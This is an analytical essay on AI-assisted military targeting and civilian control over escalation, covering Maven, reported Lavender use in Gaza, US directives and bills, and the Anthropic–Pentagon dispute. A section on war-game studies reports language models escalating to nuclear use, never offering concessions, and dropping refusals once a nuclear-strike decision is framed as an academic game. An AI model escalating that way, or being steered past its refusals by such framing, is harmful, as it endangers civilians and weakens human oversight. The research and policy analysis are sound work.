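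Someone has to judge whether attacking a new class of targets, such as power stations, is lawful, useful and worth the enemy's likely response. Software does not settle that question, but once leaders approve the attacks, it can probably turn their general permission into a list of several hundred places very quickly. They would then have little time to see what they had permitted and narrow it. In October 1950 the Joint Chiefs had several weeks to reconsider MacArthur's advance, because soldiers had to walk or drive to the border.

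Faster strikes also make leaders decide sooner what to do when the target list runs out. A list of 1,000 targets lasts almost three weeks at 50 a day, but only three days at 340. O'Connor cites Axios reporting that Cooper told the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs and the White House in July that the list of designated targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". A commander in that position can stop, strike the same places again or ask for new kinds of target. Cooper at least took the problem to his civilian superiors, so the decision was theirs. But Feldstein complains that leaders had confused the number of strikes with progress towards winning, and leaders who think that way will find it hard to stop.

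Truman and MacArthur disagreed in 1951 over whether to extend a war to another country, and nothing in the public record shows that AI has made that kind of decision faster. Trump gave the order to attack Iran. But AI may have sped up the preparation. If staffs can coordinate attacks across a theatre in hours, a president can start a war sooner after deciding to, and a commander can have a plan for a neighbouring country ready before anyone in Washington asks for one.

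The 1950 bridges raid gives a rough idea of how this would affect a veto. Washington halted that raid within three and a half hours of learning of it. If Stanley's "hours" means six, leaders who took that long would have to learn of a six-hour plan within its first two and a half hours to stop it, whereas they could learn of a two-week plan on its final day and still stop it.

### A screen for the President

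Stanley also told Congress that Maven is a "single-pane-of-glass" that gives everyone the same picture, from an operator in the field to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the President. If leaders really can see a commander's plans as he makes them, Maven could give them back much of the time it takes from them, because they would get the early notice that Truman's officials lacked about the Yalu bridges.

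Stanley does not say whether the President or his staff look at the display before strikes, or whether it shows plans as well as attacks already under way. Stanley also does not mention any way for the White House to put a strike on hold. Watching a strike on a screen gives a leader better information than Truman had, but no more power to prevent it.

With hundreds of strikes every day, one that might widen the war looks much like the rest unless somebody flags it. If the commander's own staff decide which strikes to flag, civilian leaders will depend on the commander to tell them what they need to know, as they did in Korea.

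Commanders and civilian leaders who rely on the same information can also share its mistakes, as they did with the estimates of Chinese strength in November 1950. If the Minab school appeared in Maven under its old label, it would have looked like a naval building to both Cooper's staff and the White House.

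## Does faster, machine-assisted command make escalation harder to stop?

Faster, machine-assisted command can probably make escalation harder to stop, but nobody has shown this happening from start to finish. The argument has four steps. First, software shows a commander certain options, and the commander loses sight of the others. Second, the people who should check those options approve them almost automatically. Third, hundreds of strikes, each quick and within orders, add up to a wider war that nobody chose. Fourth, the enemy uses similar tools to hit back just as fast, and leaders have to decide again before they have understood what happened the first time.

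### Fewer options, or too many

War on the Rocks distinguishes the first step from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommends it. If the options have already narrowed, he may not realise there was a choice. The article blames armed forces that reward speed and apparent certainty more than the software.

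US Air Force tests suggest the opposite. In an experiment called DASH 2, software answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, according to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

That is about 300 solutions per problem, more than any commander can read, so someone or some program has to rank them. That ranking could easily narrow the commander's choices. A long list may also lack variety, since all 300 solutions could be ways of attacking a ship, with none that leaves it alone. In November 1950 the Joint Chiefs offered only three courses of action, but two of them meant halting or withdrawing.

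### Do officers defer to the machine?

Three recent experiments tested this on military participants. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin studied US Army cadets at West Point. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a replica of a real targeting system. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues filmed actors in staged encounters and asked Australian officer cadets whether to shoot.

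| Study | Participants | Task | Effect of AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets, compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education | Decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, then reconsider after advice | When the AI was wrong, about 8% of cadets' answers switched to match it, against 18% of the public's |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel, in two experiments | Judge proposed strikes | Distrust of the AI, especially when many civilians might die |
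| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian officer cadets | Shoot or hold fire in 12 short films, some with AI labels on people and objects | No significant difference, whether the labels were right or wrong |

The West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The supposed source made little difference, but cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but in a real headquarters it would make officers dependent on whoever certified the software.

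Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably exaggerates the distrust, because it counts every cadet who kept the same answer, and many of them had presumably been right the first time. The number of trials is close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that those cadets were not excluded. Still, rejecting correct advice from a machine can be as deadly as following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

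According to the abstract of the Israeli study, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluations. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but the gap disappeared when they received more detail. Better explanations may therefore lead people to approve more strikes as well as to take more care. According to a reader's summary of the results, posted under Schneier's article, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

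The Australian result is the least relevant to a commander choosing distant targets. The cadets could see whether a man held a rifle or a camera, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. An officer who approves a strike on a building from a database entry often has nothing else to check it against.

These experiments count against the idea that trained people simply obey machines. But the West Point cadets judged only ten aircraft each and the Australians watched twelve films, which is very different from approving strikes all day, weeks into a war. None of the three experiments tested generals or presidents. Deference may also increase as the software improves. An earlier review of automation research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more of these errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who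 has just approved 200 correct targets has little reason to study the next one closely.

### Reported practice in Gaza

The most widely cited field evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza. *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) recounts an April 2024 report by the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call on a program called Lavender. The report relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender reportedly gave each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, according to Responsible Statecraft. A second program, Where's Daddy, alerted soldiers when a suspect had returned home. According to the Belgian research institute GRIP (2025), Lavender helped list 37,000 people as potential targets in the first weeks of the war.

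The most serious allegation is that many operators approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. It comes from reports mentioned in a passage from *Black Box Warfare*, which is quoted in another comment under Schneier's article. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

The Israeli military said +972 had exaggerated the role and impact of these tools. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong, and cite a later Washington Post investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

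Which account is right matters a great deal for civilian control. If tired operators were approving whatever appeared on the screen, nobody was really deciding. If commanders had knowingly accepted a lower standard of proof, that was a decision, and their superiors could have raised the standard with a single order once they knew how the system worked. According to an article in the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or machines, and several officers had long worried that the technology's speed concealed its flaws.

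The Israeli experiment and the reports from Gaza may both be accurate, because the conditions were different. Participants in a study know that researchers are watching, and they have no deadline for filling a target list. The operators in the Gaza reports were working just after an attack that had killed 1,200 Israelis. Even if the worst reports are true, they are evidence about how well operators checked the machine's output. They do not show officers carrying a war further than their government wanted, because the government had ordered the campaign.

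### Approval and control

The warning to Congress about human approval that Oliverio reported came on 16 September 2026, very probably at the hearing recorded in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission, a body of the House of Representatives, holds hearings but does not write laws. The hearing's five witnesses included Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, but no one from the Pentagon. The record also includes the +972 report on Lavender and an August New York Times article about an AI-guided drone that had killed three Ukrainians.

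A signature is arguably weak evidence of control unless the person signing could realistically have refused, which requires time to think, some information that does not come from the machine, and superiors who will tolerate a refusal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation contends that someone who must approve a thousand recommendations a day is rubber-stamping them. It contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, when he had one alarm to consider and time to doubt it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, add that AI decision-support tools have escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly assume that the tools leave people in control.

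Others in Washington are less worried. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that a person was involved in military strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Retired general David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports an attack and AI that controls it. He thinks the standard should be whether commanders and operators retain appropriate human judgement.

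The witnesses could probably accept Deptula's standard, since they complain that clicking to approve a target does not meet it. Two useful measures would be how often officers reject the software's proposals and how long they take to decide. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the software was excellent or that officers were approving its proposals without examining them, so someone would also have to check a sample of the approved targets. The figures the Pentagon gave Congress for its Maven system include neither the rejection rate nor the decision time.

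### From many strikes to a wider war

Shereshevsky considers the third step more dangerous than automation bias. He and Yuval Shany argue that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and that armed forces have always left many such targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find or hit them all. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human staff that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. An army using the AI system could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule.

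There is good evidence that capacity has grown. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. It is much less certain that greater capacity makes a war wider. Shereshevsky says his argument is theoretical and that states in a bitter urban war might cause just as much destruction without AI, up to the limits of what their staffs could manage.

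More strikes of the same kind do not necessarily extend a war to new places or enemies, but they may still provoke someone. In the autumn of 1950, steps that Washington had approved or tolerated led to a much larger war, even though they unfolded over weeks.

Speed would matter most if the enemy or a third country reacted to the total number of targets before leaders at home had noticed it. If the target list grew by 50 a day, a government that reviewed its campaign weekly would find 350 more targets each time.

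### The opponent's reply

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) sets out the competitive logic behind the fourth step. Armed forces gain an advantage if they can observe, decide and act faster than their adversary, and AI helps them do it. The adversary then has the same reason to speed up. This account of incentives is plausible, but it does not show two armies actually doing this. An enemy can also choose to wait, as the Chinese did in November 1950.

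Researchers have tried to study escalation by having language models play governments in a crisis. In 2024, one group found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), another group compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

Payne ran a longer contest between three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each of the 21 games, models led two opposing nuclear-armed powers. The games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. To simulate accidents, the game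 occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more violent one.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose all-out war once. In 95 per cent of Payne's games, both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts. This figure is easy to misread as the share of games in which anyone used a weapon.

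The models never chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when they were losing. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. An adviser that behaved this way would suggest ways for a president to reduce the violence, but never a concession.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. If the deadline explains much of it, such a model would give its most aggressive advice when leaders had the least time to question it.

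Further tests appeared in August 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in charge of an imaginary country competing for a resource called "oranium", and varied only the language of the instructions. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

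### What a simulated crisis cannot show

That change of behaviour suggests that war games may be a poor guide to the advice a model would give an officer who described a real crisis, because the model may treat a war game as a game. The rules can also reward violence. In the oranium game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and using them wins the game. Payne's games also all had a winner, and most ended in a knockout.

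Payne's models played heads of government, with nobody above them to overrule them, so the games cannot show whether a president could stop a commander who was using such a model. They also cannot test the fourth step, because both sides moved simultaneously each turn and neither gained by reacting faster.

Real commanders have soldiers to lose and careers to protect, and they know the people who give them orders. MacArthur thought the order to halt the Yalu bridges raid endangered his army, but he obeyed it. A commander can also ignore a machine's advice, as many participants in the Israeli experiment seemed inclined to do. Payne's tournament had no human players, so we can't directly compare its results with what people would have done in the same crises. The makers of his three models have also released newer ones since. His results justify testing any model before a headquarters uses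 it for advice, but they are a poor basis for predicting what the headquarters would do.

### The case that AI gives leaders time

Supporters of military AI counter that if software does the staff work in a minute, people have longer to think about whether the plan is wise. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal International Security, argues that good data and clear human judgement become more valuable as machines make prediction easier. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that, "in a perfect world", AI can free soldiers and civilians for higher-level choices, including how to comply with the laws of war.

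The best figures for this view come from a later Air Force experiment, DASH 3. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the plans from the best programs were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were workable. This compares the best software with typical human performance, and a workable plan can still be a bad idea, but the gap is large. If half of a tired staff's plans would fail, better software may prevent mistakes that no president would have heard about.

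Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the DASH 3 team saw no invented information, but that planning software made subtle errors in earlier Air Force tests. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes a general who gave examples of mistakes, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. He expected the error rate to fall, but said a person would still have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Subtle errors take time and expertise to find, so review uses up some of the time saved in planning.

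Faster planning gives leaders more time to consider an attack only if the attack keeps its original start time. If the plan is ready 18 minutes sooner and the aircraft also leave 18 minutes sooner, leaders get no extra time.

Critics expect commanders to attack sooner for fear that the enemy will attack first. Officers' descriptions of the benefits offer some evidence for this. The U.S. Air Force reported that after DASH 2, the colonel in charge welcomed the chance to "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", or run several attacks at once. The XVIII Airborne Corps used its gain in efficiency to do the same work with about a hundredth of the people. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* points out that having several people cross-check each target would cancel some of the software's efficiency gains. A commander under pressure to strike more targets has a reason to cut those checks.

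But leaders can choose not to use the time they save to act faster. A government fighting a much weaker enemy can usually wait an hour before attacking a fixed target such as a building. The pressure to act faster is strongest when targets move or an enemy strike may be minutes away.

### Which steps have direct evidence

Only the second step has direct evidence from both experiments and war, and the two differ. In experiments, military participants often doubt machines, while disputed reports from Gaza describe officers approving targets in seconds. The volume of targets and the pressure on officers may explain the difference, but nobody has yet properly tested their effects on experienced officers.

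For the first step, the Air Force's tests show that software produces more options, but not whether those options include restraint. Payne's games suggest they may not. For the third step, there is strong evidence that capacity grows, but very little that greater capacity spreads a war to new places or enemies. The fourth step rests mainly on reasoning about rivals' incentives.

A president who wants to keep a veto therefore has most reason to worry about the second and third steps together. If officers stop checking individual strikes closely, they are less likely to notice one that could bring another country into the war, and the president may not learn of it until that country responds.

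## Who sets the limits on AI-assisted force in the United States?

The President and the Secretary of Defense set most of the limits, through orders and policies that they can change without asking Congress. So far Congress has mainly required the Pentagon to report on what it does. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and to revise its main policy on autonomous weapons. That same month, the congressional committees that oversee the Pentagon approved bills on the same policy. As of early December there was no public sign of a revised policy or a final law.

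### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a version from 2012. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or get further input from an operator.

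Two civilian under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a new kind of autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. A similar panel must approve it again before troops can use it. The Vice Chairman can therefore block a weapon that the civilians want, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense, another civilian, can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons or to supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that protect crewed ships and bases by shooting down incoming missiles.

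According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the policy does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports have often said it does. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the policy's review of weapons is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through it.

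### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive sets no minimum level of human judgement. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People may exercise their judgement well before an attack, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets.

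Some flexibility makes sense, because a sailor defending a ship against missiles has seconds, while a planner studying a building may have weeks. But the word "appropriate" does not specify how long an officer should spend on each target, what evidence to consult besides the software, or how many targets one person may approve in an hour. So a headquarters that spent 20 seconds on each approval and one that spent an hour could both claim to comply.

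Officials have made the rule sound stricter than it is. In June 2026 the Pentagon said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's process for approving weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The statement may still describe current practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that nobody has reported American forces attacking with fully autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so.

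### How far the directive reaches decision-support software

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Maven proposes targets and a person chooses among them, so on an ordinary reading the directive does not cover it. Counting Maven as part of a weapon would make little difference, because the Department of Defense lists drawing an operator's attention to possible targets, and ranking the selected ones, among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons, which need no senior review. Maven, which helped prepare thousands of strikes on Iran, could therefore enter service with less scrutiny under this directive than a single new autonomous drone.

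*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should close part of this gap. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, but people tend to apply the definition only to drones and munitions. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that can select a target and order a strike without an operator. That would include a future program that gave the orders itself, but not Maven as long as an officer approved each target, even after a cursory review.

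Semi-autonomous weapons raise a similar problem. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as all tanks of one model. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. If they may, the commander has approved a search of an area and may not know what else is in it.

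The directive also has little to do with the decision to widen a war. A commander's freedom to attack a new country or class of targets depends on the President's orders and on the rules of engagement, which state when, where and against whom the military may use force. The directive requires commanders to follow those rules but does not set them. Even a much stricter version would not require anyone to tell the President about a strike like the one on the Yalu bridges.

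### The memorandum of 5 June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump's order on military and intelligence AI, blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff "without delay". It gives the Secretary of Defense, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires him to review it every year.

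The memorandum's safeguards require agencies to test their AI systems and make sure they are controllable, which it defines as able to be monitored and, when necessary, corrected. The revised directive must also respect the chain of command. But the paragraph on accountability makes commanders answerable for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention approving targets.

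The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal points out that the memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would carry it out. The memorandum by itself removes very few limits on weapons, because the 2023 directive stays in force until the Pentagon replaces it. The memorandum's effect on weapons therefore depends on what the Secretary writes.

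The 90 days ended on 3 September. Three months later the Pentagon had apparently not published a revised directive, so nobody outside the government can say whether or how it has changed. The work may be late, or the Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it. The annual defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but the committees could know about a revision without the public hearing of it.

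### The bills in Congress

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive and take certain issues into account. It is separate from the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a House bill from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Tom Barrett. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill is much more detailed than the House committee's, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

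| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's defence bill | Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same phrase, plus "ultimate human responsibility" | "Human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal use |
| How people choose or check targets | No fixed procedure | Keep records of the data and logic behind target selection | For five years, commanders check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source |
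| Who could change the rule | The Pentagon | Congress | Congress |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force, as far as the public knows | Apparently not law | Apparently not law |

The Senate text would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if it fails. It would also require the Pentagon to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would turn the directive's review process into law. Unlike the directive, the text covers planning. NOTUS reports that it would forbid the armed forces to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

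The Senate text still does not define that phrase. Small Wars Journal probably went too far in suggesting that a provision from Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot, would effectively override Trump's memorandum by keeping people involved in lethal decisions. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and officers could satisfy an undefined standard with very quick approvals. The requirement to keep records may matter more, because investigators could see how long an officer took and what information he had.

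The Senate text would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not stop software from choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. It also would not settle which people may make the launch or detonation decision. During the Cold War, presidents gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons.

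The separate House bill may be less strict than it sounds, because its wording offers a choice. If "human oversight" alone is enough, an operator who watches a weapon and can stop it might satisfy the law without approving any particular target. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reports that the bill exempts missile defence. The bill's most concrete rule, the check against a non-AI source, could catch a program that mistook a bus for a missile launcher. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because an outdated entry that an analyst typed into a database years ago is also a non-AI source.

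The House committee approved its defence bill late on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee finished its version on 10 June and sent it to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it even though it contained his provision, objecting to its $1.15 trillion cost and to giving the administration "another blank check". The watchdog group POGO (2026) has called the annual bill "almost done", but as of early December there was no public sign that it had become law or that the separate House bill had passed either chamber. The separate bill's ideas could still enter the final defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass every year.

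### What Congress knew about Iran

In the first days of the war, the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee knew little about how American forces were using AI. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman, told NOTUS he did not have enough detail to know whether a person approved every strike. "My plate is full already," he said. "I'm not looking for detail like that." Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said Congress needed "a lot more information" and promised to push for classified briefings.

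Sen. Mark Kelly tried to get an answer in an open Senate hearing that week. According to his office's transcript, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*, he asked Major General Steven Marks whether AI was helping to choose targets in Iran. He was particularly interested in LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone. Marks offered a classified briefing. Kelly then asked whether a person had to make the final decision to strike or a drone could attack by itself once activated. Marks replied that every system must comply with the law of armed conflict, which did not answer the question.

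Secrecy is reasonable while a drone is in combat, since the enemy could use details of its software. The members may also have learned more in private later. But secrecy was not Rogers's problem, because he had the standing to ask for the information and said he was not looking for it. The Senate committees of 1951 took secret testimony at length because MacArthur's dismissal had caused a political uproar, whereas the way American forces approve targets had not caused one by the first week of the Iran war.

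### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic, a private company, was trying to set limits on the Pentagon's use of AI that Congress had not set. Its contract with the Pentagon included safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to require companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected the change. Axios reports that the use of AI in that month's raid to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, had already strained relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

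The Pentagon officially named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, and the administration moved to end federal work with the company. Liang calls the measures "unprecedented". NOTUS cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Anthropic's software to plan strikes on Iran after officials announced a ban on the company. The forces had apparently come to depend on Anthropic, even though their leaders would not accept its terms.

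The Pentagon said that it did not want to eliminate human oversight but would not let a company impose conditions. This is a serious argument about civilian control, because voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a supplier that could switch off a model during a campaign would have a power over operations that no general has. To address that danger, the June memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which forces depend. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions lasting up to a year.

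Anthropic's refusal was narrower, since the company objected to contract terms and the Pentagon could look for another supplier. The phrase "any lawful use" also protects people only as far as the law does. As Kelly told the Senate hearing, Congress had set no clear legal framework for AI in lethal operations. Without one, the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to rely mainly on the general laws of war and on a directive that the Secretary can rewrite.

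### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). It is meant to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Each service will set up its own part of the command, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

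The schedule for the Autonomous Warfare Command is fast. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a choice of commander. The command should have its first working capability by 1 October 2027.

Creating a new unified command of this kind requires a law. The Senate committee's bill would create something similar, a robotics command that would train forces, develop doctrine and send its systems into operations through other commands. Its commander would supply weapons to the officer running a war rather than run the war himself, as MacArthur did. According to the November memorandum, if Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Much of the command could therefore already be operating even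 if Congress refused to create it in full.

### Civilians who want more speed

In 1951 civilian leaders held back General MacArthur, who wanted to widen the Korean War, but in 2026 much of the pressure for speed comes from civilians. Hegseth told the armed forces in January to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", and Trump's June memorandum gave agencies deadlines of 90 and 120 days. Many officers want faster tools too, but they are also carrying out their leaders' policy.

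A president could want the fastest targeting system available and still forbid its use outside one country, so adopting software quickly is different from escalating a war. But the same leaders also decide how much checking to require. The Pentagon cut the team at Central Command that worked to prevent civilian deaths. Its 2027 budget request would cut the office that tests new weapons by two-thirds, according to Liang, although the Senate bill relies on that office to make sure autonomous systems work as intended.

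Civilian control determines who decides, but it does not require the decision to be cautious. Truman's government showed this in 1950 when it approved the advance into North Korea. If a president wants more strikes, an obedient commander will provide them, and the civilian veto will remain but go unused. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. His concern is as much about the president's choices as about any general's.

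Officers may then be the ones urging delay. They can warn of risks, ask for clearer orders and refuse unlawful ones, and the Vice Chairman can vote against a new weapon, but they cannot properly go much further. An officer who secretly slowed a lawful campaign because he thought it unwise would replace the President's judgement with his own, as MacArthur did when he spoiled the ceasefire offer.

### What Congress can do that a president cannot

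A law binds a president and his successors until Congress changes it, but any of them can change a presidential order without Congress. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor who spoke to Small Wars Journal, said that the executive can also reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise Pentagon directives without approval from Congress. Congress can, for example, publish error rates, pay for testers who delay the president's programmes or investigate his decisions, all of which a president is free to do himself but may prefer to avoid.

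The reporting laws in force are modest. One requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons. Another, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, gives the Secretary 30 days to report any waiver of Directive 3000.09, including its reason and expected duration. If the Pentagon had issued a waiver on the first day of the Iran campaign, Congress might not have learned of it until the thirtieth, by which time American forces would have hit about 10,000 of the 13,000 targets at the average rate.

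Congress therefore cannot provide a civilian veto over a particular strike. It could do more before a war, by setting conditions on funding, passing rules and refusing to confirm a commander. Afterwards, it could investigate what happened. All of this depends on members' willingness to act. Members of a president's own party have little reason to embarrass him, and his opponents may care more about embarrassing him than about fixing the problem. But the House bill had bipartisan sponsors, and the Republican majority accepted the Senate text, which suggests that party loyalty does not always determine how members act.

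### The case for leaving these choices to the executive

Supporters of executive discretion argue that technology changes faster than law. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any AI policy may be out of date within six months and has to account for what adversaries are doing. A detailed statute could require a safeguard that no longer works or forbid one that nobody had thought of when the law was written. The Pentagon can also draw on secret tests and intelligence that it could not discuss in open debate.

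CSIS adds that caution carries risks. It reports that Russia is using a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in Ukraine and learning from each attack, and argues that the United States cannot keep up by deliberating. American drones that need a constant radio link become useless when an enemy jams it. The US government has also argued that automated targeting can reduce civilian deaths by making strikes more accurate. If so, a rule that delayed such weapons could lead to more civilian deaths.

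Another argument is that the Constitution gives the President command of the armed forces, and officers need one source of orders in a war. Congress would be poorly placed to decide how an officer should approve each target, and its 535 members could not agree in time.

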